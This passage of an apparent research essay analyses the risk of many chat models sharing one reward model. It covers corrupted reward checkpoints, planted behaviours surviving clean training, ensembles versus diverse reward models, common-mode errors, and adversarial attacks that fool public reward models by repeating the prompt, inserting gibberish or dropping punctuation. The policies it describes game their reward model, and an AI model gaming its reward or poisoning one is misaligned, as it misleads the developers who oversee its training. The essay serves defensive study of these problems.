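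Training an affected policy further on clean preferences would be cheaper, but may not fully repair it. Sanderson and colleagues found that clean preference training reduced a behavior planted during fine-tuning to almost nothing. When the preference data was also corrupt, the behavior survived in the larger models. They conclude that clean training suppresses the behavior without removing it. However, in a longer training sequence, a clean round of DPO suppressed the behavior so well that a corrupted reward model could not bring it back, which is evidence against this conclusion.

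Repair can start only when developers and users know which chat models learned from the corrupted checkpoint. Chang and colleagues' report on the Amazon model names the exact reward model, the prompts and the training iteration that produced the released version. If someone found a fault in that reward model, any reader of the report could see that the chat model might have it too.

Most developers publish much less. Hugging Face's guide to describing models, *Model Cards*, lists standard fields for the base model, the training datasets and a newer version, but none for a reward model. The publisher of a corrupted reward model could use the newer-version field to point visitors to a replacement, but nothing would direct them to the chat models trained on the old one unless those models' developers had mentioned it in free text or a custom tag.

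A new field would help only if developers filled it in. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face in August 2025. Developers had named a base model for only 29.6 percent of them and a training dataset for 7.1 percent. Among the better-known models studied further, nearly a fifth of the dataset names did not match anything on the platform.

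If developers named their reward models as rarely as they name their datasets, a warning would identify one or two of the 20 chat models in the example. The number would probably be higher for widely used chat models, since most uploads are obscure and more than nine in ten have no "likes".

*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) found that missing records keep developers from reconstructing a model's history even when they want to. One proposed remedy is an AI bill of materials, a list of a model's components like the ones software companies keep for their products. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) argues that such lists will remain theoretical until there is a reliable way to recover the missing information. For a reward model, a useful entry would identify the exact file, the training stages that used its scores and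 any datasets it labelled.

### Comparisons with software and banking

Security researchers had a similar debate when the US Air Force decided to run nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers. Ken Birman and Fred Schneider reported the conclusions of an expert workshop on the plan in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (2008). Identical software protects against attacks on badly configured machines, because experts can design one secure configuration for all of them. But it makes attacks on flaws in the software worse, because every machine has the same flaws.

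Variety also creates a risk. Computers on the same network often trust one another, so an attacker can break into the most vulnerable one and use it to reach the rest. The closest equivalent for chat models is an attacker who needs to corrupt only one model and can target the least secure of several reward models.

Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, recommend combining identical software with automated diversity, which randomly changes details such as where each copy of a program stores its data in memory without changing what the program does. An attack that relies on those details usually crashes the program instead of taking control of it.

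Rearranging a corrupted reward model's weights would not help if its scores stayed the same, because those scores would still train chat models in the same harmful way. A software patch fixes every machine that installs it, but correcting the reward model would not fix chat models already trained with it. Unlike a computer virus, which can spread before anyone reacts, a corrupted reward model affects a new chat model only when a developer trains with it, so an early warning could prevent much of the harm.

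Prospect's *when monoculture leads to monofailure* describes two failures of widely used software, one easier to notice than the other. In July 2024, a faulty product from the security company CrowdStrike left computers unable to restart. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, Russian hackers used a fake update to break into tens of thousands of sensitive computers. Corruption in a reward model would be more like the SolarWinds attack, because it would come through a trusted supplier and the chat models would still work normally in most respects.

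Banks, by comparison, can fail together without an attacker. Nicholas Beale, David Rand and colleagues (2011) showed in *Individual versus Systemic Risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* that a bank can lower its own risk by spreading its investments, but banks are more likely to fail together if they all spread them in the same way.

Suppose there are three banks and three investments, and each investment has an independent 10 percent chance of becoming worthless. A bank fails if it loses more than half its money. If each bank puts everything into a different investment, each fails 10 percent of the time, and all three fail together 0.1 percent of the time. If every bank divides its money equally among the three investments, each fails only 2.8 percent of the time, but they always fail together.

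Whether the public is better off depends again on how fast harm grows. If it grows with the square of the number of failed banks, the expected harm is 0.36 when the banks specialize and 0.25 when they diversify in the same way. If it grows with the cube, the figures are 0.49 and 0.76, and specializing is better. Developers would be in a similar position if each averaged the scores of the same five reward models. Each would depend less on any one checkpoint, but a flaw that survived the averaging would reach all their chat models.

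The comparison is weaker for developers who use a single reward model because, unlike the banks, they do not lower their own risk by spreading it. Bank failures are also easier to see. Customers of a failed bank know they must go elsewhere, while someone who gets confident but harmful medical advice from a chat model may have no reason to try another. Regulators can make banks disclose their investments, but nobody keeps a comparable record of which reward models developers use.

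## How much using different reward models would help

Developers could use more than one reward model in two ways. They could all use the same ensemble, a group of reward models whose scores are averaged. The average should make fewer mistakes than a single reward model, but every chat model would still be exposed to its remaining mistakes. Alternatively, each developer could use a different reward model, which would be polyculture. Each reward model would make as many mistakes as before, but the reward models would have fewer mistakes in common.

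### A shared ensemble or polyculture

Suppose five developers each use a reward model to choose between the same two responses, one of which is better by 1 point. Five equally accurate reward models are available. Each estimates the gap with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 1 point, and a developer delivers the worse response whenever the error reverses the ranking. The table shows the chance that a user gets only the worse response, depending on how many of the five developers' chat models they try.

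| Arrangement | Correlation between errors | User tries one | User tries two | User tries all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All use one reward model | – | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Each uses a different one | 0 | 15.9% | 2.5% | 0.01% |
| All use the average of five | 0 | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Each uses a different one | 0.5 | 15.9% | 6.3% | 1.5% |
| All use the average of five | 0.5 | 9.8% | 9.8% | 9.8% |

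The ensemble is better for someone who uses only one chat model, while polyculture is better for someone who tries all five and can recognize the best answer. For someone who tries two, the ensemble is better if the errors are independent, and polyculture is better if their correlation is 0.5.

Hedden and Raghavan argue for ensembles in hiring. They simulated a market with 1,000 applicants in which each firm's estimate of an applicant was the true value plus random noise. Firms hired the best people when they all used the average of their estimates. Hires were nearly as good under polyculture, where each firm used its own estimate, and somewhat worse when all firms shared a single estimate. Under polyculture, the firms collectively had the same information as when they averaged, but each decision used only a small part of it.

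An ensemble may also be harder to game. An applicant who learns to beat one firm's test raises only one of the scores in the average, so real improvement can help the applicant more than gaming a test. The same should hold for a policy in training. A policy that exploits a flaw in one of five equally weighted reward models gains only a fifth of the points it would gain if that model were the only evaluator.

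Hedden and Raghavan also point out that one algorithm can always reproduce the outcomes of polyculture by simulating it. This point does not carry over well to chat models, because a shared evaluator could do this only by scoring the same response differently for different developers, who would then no longer be sharing an evaluator in any useful sense.

They doubt that ensembles are practical in hiring. One firm may use a personality test and another may search applicants' social media, and collecting all of this may not be worth the effort. Asking every hiring manager for an opinion could defeat the purpose of having an algorithm. Reward models are easier to combine because developers can download them. It is harder to tell how much independent information each one adds.

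### The effective number of evaluators

Averaging removes only the part of the errors that differs between reward models. Suppose $J$ reward models have errors with the same variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$ between pairs. The variance of their average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right) = \frac{\sigma^2}{J_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}.$$

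The effective number of evaluators, $J_{\text{eff}}$, is the number of independent reward models whose average would be as accurate as the actual ensemble's. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) traces the formula to survey sampling. The same formula accounts for the earlier estimate that 1,000 raters working in groups provide about as much information as 48 unrelated people.

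| Reward models averaged | $\rho = 0.1$ | $\rho = 0.25$ | $\rho = 0.5$ | $\rho = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.09 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 1.10 |
| Upper limit | 10 | 4 | 2 | 1.11 |

Five reward models with an error correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to only about 1.7 independent ones, and adding more can't raise that number above 2. The limit is $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the error correlation, so finding reward models with less correlated errors soon becomes more useful than adding more of the same kind.

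Best-of-n can use up the gain from averaging. Drawing more responses gives the developer more chances to find one that the evaluator badly overrates. Afrin and Shihab prove that, if very large errors are rare enough, the selected response's expected overrating is at most

$$\sqrt{2v\log n},$$

where $v$ is the variance of the evaluator's error, leaving aside any error that is the same for every response to the prompt. With one reward model, a variance of 1 and 16 draws, the limit is about 2.4 points. Averaging five with a correlation of 0.5 reduces it to 1.8, but it returns to 2.4 if the developer draws about 100 responses instead of 16.

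Afrin and Shihab also measured the effective number for four real reward models: two small ones from OpenAssistant, one built on Gemma and one built on Mistral. On responses from two small chat models, the four had an effective number of about 1.5, which corresponds to an error correlation slightly above 0.5.

This figure could be too low. The researchers did not know the true quality of the responses, so they used a fifth reward model's scores as a substitute. Any mistake in those scores looks like an error shared by all four models. If the fifth model were as inaccurate as the other four, four models with independent errors would appear to count as only 1.6 independent models.

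Mathematics problems avoid this difficulty because a program can check the answers. A small chat model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school-level problems, and at least one answer was correct for about 37 percent of the problems. Choosing answers by the average score of five reward models gave a correct answer for 10 percent of the problems. That was 2.8 percentage points better than the typical single reward model (95 percent interval 0.3 to 5.8 points). None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly beat a plain average.

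Language-model judges may be no more independent. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2026 study by Guneet Kohli in which nine leading judges from seven model families had only about two effective votes between them.

### What disagreement cannot reveal

A developer can find errors made by only some members of an ensemble by looking for responses on which the members disagree, but this cannot reveal common-mode errors, which all the members make together.

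Suppose three reward models, on a common scale, each give a response a score of 8. The response may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 5 and all three models may have overrated it by 3 points. Afrin and Shihab prove that this ambiguity is general, since adding any amount to a response's true quality and subtracting it from every reward model's error leaves all the scores unchanged. The scores alone therefore can't be used to separate quality from common-mode error without further assumptions about how the errors arise.

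Disagreement can also raise a false alarm. If the three scores are 5, 8 and 11 and the response deserves an 8, the average is exactly right. To separate the two effects, write each reward model's error as $c + u_j$, where $c$ is common to all of them and $u_j$ is its own, and assume that these parts are independent. Then

$$\text{variance of the average error} = \text{Var}(c) + \frac{\text{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\text{Var}(u).$$

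The common error $c$ appears only in the first expression. Adding reward models to the ensemble does not reduce it, and measuring their disagreement does not detect it.

Detecting it takes an outside check, such as a careful human judgment or a program that tests the answer. The check may itself be wrong, which is how the substitute reward model could have distorted the count of 1.5. Two checks solve this if their mistakes are unrelated to each other and to the ensemble's, because the ensemble will then consistently disagree with both only where the ensemble is wrong.

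Such checks are hardest to find for open-ended requests. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families that they had kept out of the ensembles. The two models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one measured quality poorly on the open-ended prompts. Even on mathematics, they had only 80 pairs of responses, and their method for guaranteeing a limit on the error would have needed about 100,000 to be informative.

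### Different pretraining and different fine-tuning

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) ran the founding experiment on how to make reward models differ. They pretrained a T5 language model five times, changing only the random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of text the model saw. They then fine-tuned each of the five into a reward model five times, again changing only the seed, to produce 25 reward models for each task and model size.

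On ordinary test data, all 25 reward models were about equally accurate. For the largest size, average accuracy on a summarization task was 71.4 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when picking the best of 16 responses, two reward models with different pretraining chose differently more than half the time. When a reward model picked a response, others built from the same pretrained model also tended to overrate it, while those with different pretraining scored it noticeably lower.

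The researchers then averaged five reward models at a time. In best-of-n summarization, they counted how often the selected summary beat one from the chat model before selection:

| Evaluator | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One reward model, on average | 85.3% |
| Five with the same pretraining and different fine-tuning | 87.3% |
| Five with different pretraining | 90% |

The scores in these comparisons came from a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so it could have shared some of the ensemble's errors. Ensembles also did better than single reward models when the results were rated with a separate language model, PaLM 2. In those ratings, ensembles with different pretraining again had an advantage for summaries, but the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly for a helpful assistant.

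Some flaws remained in every ensemble. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies by reinforcement learning on the average of five differently pretrained reward models, summaries doubled in length and copied twice as much text from the original. When they rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which are easy to get wrong. An assistant trained to be helpful wrote about half its answers as lists, although only about 8 percent of responses in the preference data were lists. Three of the five reward models produced a similar rise in lists when used alone, and averaging them with the other two did not prevent it.

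Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training pushes a policy toward responses very unlike those in the preference data, and that the reward models all make the same errors when extrapolating to these responses. The reward models in each ensemble had the same architecture and learned from the same labels. Reward models from different companies might therefore differ more, although many also share preference data.

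Other work has mostly refined this picture. Thomas Coste and colleagues ran a similar study at about the same time and were more optimistic. According to Afrin and Shihab, they found that cautious ways of combining scores could greatly reduce reward hacking, especially when the preference labels were noisy. The labels in Coste's study came from a model, whereas most of those in *Helping or Herding?* came from people. Alexandre Ramé and colleagues later proposed averaging the reward models' weights, so that only one reward model has to run during training. This method has been used only for reward models with the same pretraining, which are less diverse.

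### Whether public reward models err differently

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) offer the best evidence that public reward models have different weaknesses in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*. They attacked three highly ranked reward models, two from NVIDIA's Nemotron family and one from Skywork, which has 27 billion parameters and is built on Gemma. For each target, they used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write responses that the target scored high but a second reward model scored very low.

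| Target | Share of attacks that fooled it, by human judgment | Example of a weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | High scores for repeating the prompt |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | High scores despite gibberish in the middle of a long text |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | High scores for text without punctuation |

Attacks involving the Skywork model transferred only weakly, and attacks on one Nemotron model did not work on the other, even though both come from the same company. If most weaknesses were like these, polyculture would work well, because a trick that one policy learned would earn no reward from another developer's reward model. So would an ensemble, because its other members would give such responses low scores.

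However, the method could find only weaknesses that the second reward model did not share. For two of the targets, Skywork and the larger Nemotron model, the second reward model was the smaller Nemotron model. Attacks on those targets could hardly have transferred to the smaller model, because the researchers had trained the attacker to get low scores from it. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss a response that every reward model overrates. Their results show that public reward models have many separate weaknesses, but they don't show that the models share only a few.

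The study also suggests that disagreement between reward models is a good warning sign when it is extreme but mostly noise when it is slight. In a simulation where the researchers knew the true scores, the gap between two reward models' scores had a correlation of only −0.05 with the quality of ordinary responses. For responses written by the attacker, where the gaps were much larger, the correlation was −0.70.

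Some other biases depend on the base model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* tested ten leading reward models with 54 questions about the best or worst thing ever. On the questions about the best thing, models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual goals and achievement ("agency"), such as "success", while those built on Gemma favored words about relationships ("communion"), such as "friends".

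Both groups of reward models favored communion words over agency words, but to different degrees. Among the ten highest-scoring words, Gemma-based reward models had an average of five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based ones had 3.7 and 2.3. The language models already differed in the same way before they were turned into reward models. When the researchers trained their own reward models on identical preference data, the difference was surprisingly durable.

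Two developers who choose different Llama-based reward models would therefore probably share this bias, even if the reward models came from different companies. If one of them chose a Gemma-based reward model instead, their biases would differ. Neither freedom nor love is the correct answer, so polyculture has an advantage over an ensemble here. An ensemble that averaged the two kinds of reward model would give every chat model the same compromise, while separate reward models could leave users a choice between chat models with different values.

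Changing the base model may do little about some social stereotypes. In the test where most reward models favored gender stereotypes, Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that leading models also tended to favor stereotypes about occupation but reject those about race and religion. Across 24 models, those that scored higher on RewardBench tended to avoid racial and religious stereotypes more (rank correlations of 0.56 and 0.52) but gender stereotypes less (−0.37). A developer who replaced one top-ranked reward model with another could easily get the same gender stereotypes.

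In their safety test, four of the five reward models they examined closely also had more trouble recognizing discriminatory responses than any other kind of unsafe response. Those four ranked the safe response above the discriminatory one in 76 to 86 percent of pairs, compared with 91 to 96 percent when the unsafe response contained harmful information. The models may have failed on different pairs despite their similar error rates, so this is weaker evidence of common-mode error than a shared preference for stereotypes is.

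By contrast, reward models differed in the direction of their bias in the same study's pronoun test, so averaging them would partly cancel it. Under polyculture, chat models could learn opposite biases, and users who noticed could switch models.

### Several models from one dataset

Developers who can't obtain separate preference data might still try to train reward models that fail on different prompts. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Lee Cohen, Jon Kleinberg and Omer Reingold ask when this is possible. Their theory covers binary classifiers, and they have not tested it on reward models.

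Suppose a training method produces a model that fails a certain case 10 percent of the time. Three models trained on separate datasets would all fail it 0.1 percent of the time. If a developer instead trains three models on one dataset, changing only the random seed, the result depends on the cause of the failures:

- If one dataset in ten is misleading about the case, and every model trained on such a dataset fails, all three models fail together 10 percent of the time.
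- If every dataset is adequate but one seed in ten leads to failure, all three fail together only 0.1 percent of the time.

The method's failures therefore need to depend on the seed and not on the dataset. Cohen and colleagues use a property called replicability. A method is replicable if, with the seed held fixed, it gives nearly the same results on any two datasets from the same population. If changing the dataset rarely changes the prediction, most failures must come from the seed, which the developer can redraw.

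Let $q$ be the probability that one model fails the case, and let $\tau$ be the highest probability that two datasets lead to different predictions with the same seed. If $q$ is below one half, then for at least a share $1-\sqrt{\tau}$ of datasets, the probability that $k$ models all fail is at most

$$\left(2q + \sqrt{\tau}\right)^k.$$

With $q = 0.1$, $\tau = 0.01$ and five models, the limit is 0.24 percent, and it holds for at least 90 percent of datasets. A single model would fail 10 percent of the time.

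Replicability takes a lot of data, since the amount needed grows at least roughly in proportion to $1/\tau^2$. Cohen and colleagues recommend that developers who don't want replicability for other reasons collect more data and train each model on a separate part of it. They also consider a developer with a fixed amount of data. In some settings, two models trained on separate halves are less likely to fail together than one model trained on all the data and used twice, even though each of the two is weaker.

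Changing the seed cannot make up for information missing from the data. Suppose one preference pair in 1,000 concerns a rare illness, and reward models judge advice about it badly unless they have seen an example. A random sample of 1,000 pairs has a 37 percent chance of containing no example, in which case every reward model trained on it may fail. The chance of having no example falls to 0.7 percent with 5,000 pairs and 0.09 percent with 7,000. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the amount of data must grow in proportion to $\log(1/\gamma)$ to reduce the probability of joint failure to $\gamma$, however many models the developer trains.

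This calculation assumes the labels are correct. Splitting the data or adding to it does not remove a consistent bias among the annotators. Cohen and colleagues note that shared noise in the labels can itself cause models to fail together.

A shared base model has a similar effect. Suppose half of base models produce reward models that fail a case 2 percent of the time, and the other half produce reward models that fail it 18 percent of the time. Two reward models built on separately chosen base models both fail 1 percent of the time. If they share a base model but are otherwise independent, both fail 1.64 percent of the time. With five reward models, sharing a base model makes it more than nine times as likely that all five fail. This fits Eisenstein and colleagues' finding that new pretraining seeds helped more than new fine-tuning seeds.

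### The costs of diversity

If all developers want the best reward model, polyculture means some must use a weaker one. Suppose the example at the start of this section has two developers, and one switches to a reward model whose typical error is 1.3 times as large. That developer's users then get the worse response 22.1 percent of the time, up from 15.9. If the two reward models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, people who try both chat models get the worse response from both 7.9 percent of the time, down from 15.9. If everyone else divides evenly between the two chat models, the switch helps users overall only if more than about 28 percent of all users try both.

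A weak reward model can also make an ensemble less accurate. With the same correlation, a plain average of two reward models is less accurate than the better one alone if the weaker one's typical error is more than about 1.3 times the better one's.

These figures apply to best-of-n sampling. The loss in quality may be smaller in reinforcement learning, because Malik and colleagues found that well-matched reward models with very different benchmark scores produced policies of nearly equal quality.

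Using more reward models also means auditing more of them. As the example of 20 chat models showed, auditing one checkpoint five times independently can catch more problems than auditing five checkpoints once each. An ensemble offers some protection because its sound members can outweigh a corrupt one. In Puri and Prakash's tests, the original Llama version scored sound advice higher by a much wider margin than the corrupted versions scored harmful advice higher, so the average of the original and one corrupted version would still favor sound advice in a typical pair.

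Public reward models use different scales, so their scores have to be rescaled before they are averaged. Otherwise, the model with the widest range of scores would dominate the average. Ensembles that use the median or the lowest score instead also require the reward models to have the same zero point for each prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues changed their training method to ensure this, but a developer who downloads trained reward models has to rescale their scores on a common set of responses.

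Polyculture takes little extra computing if each developer downloads a different existing checkpoint, whereas an ensemble of five 8-billion-parameter reward models needs about five times as much computing as a single one for every response it scores. Pretraining new base models just to make reward models differ would take far more, so in practice developers would have to rely on the variety among existing families such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma.

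Developers could instead spend the money on repairing one reward model. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of their successful attacks to the preference data as examples of bad responses, retrained the reward model, and repeated the process. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked. Policies trained on the repaired reward model kept improving on the original chat model for two to three times as many training steps as those trained on an ordinary one. The whole process took 672 hours on A100 chips, compared with 224 for standard training. If the publisher of a popular checkpoint did this once, every developer who downloaded it would benefit, but any weakness the attack had missed would still reach all of their chat models.
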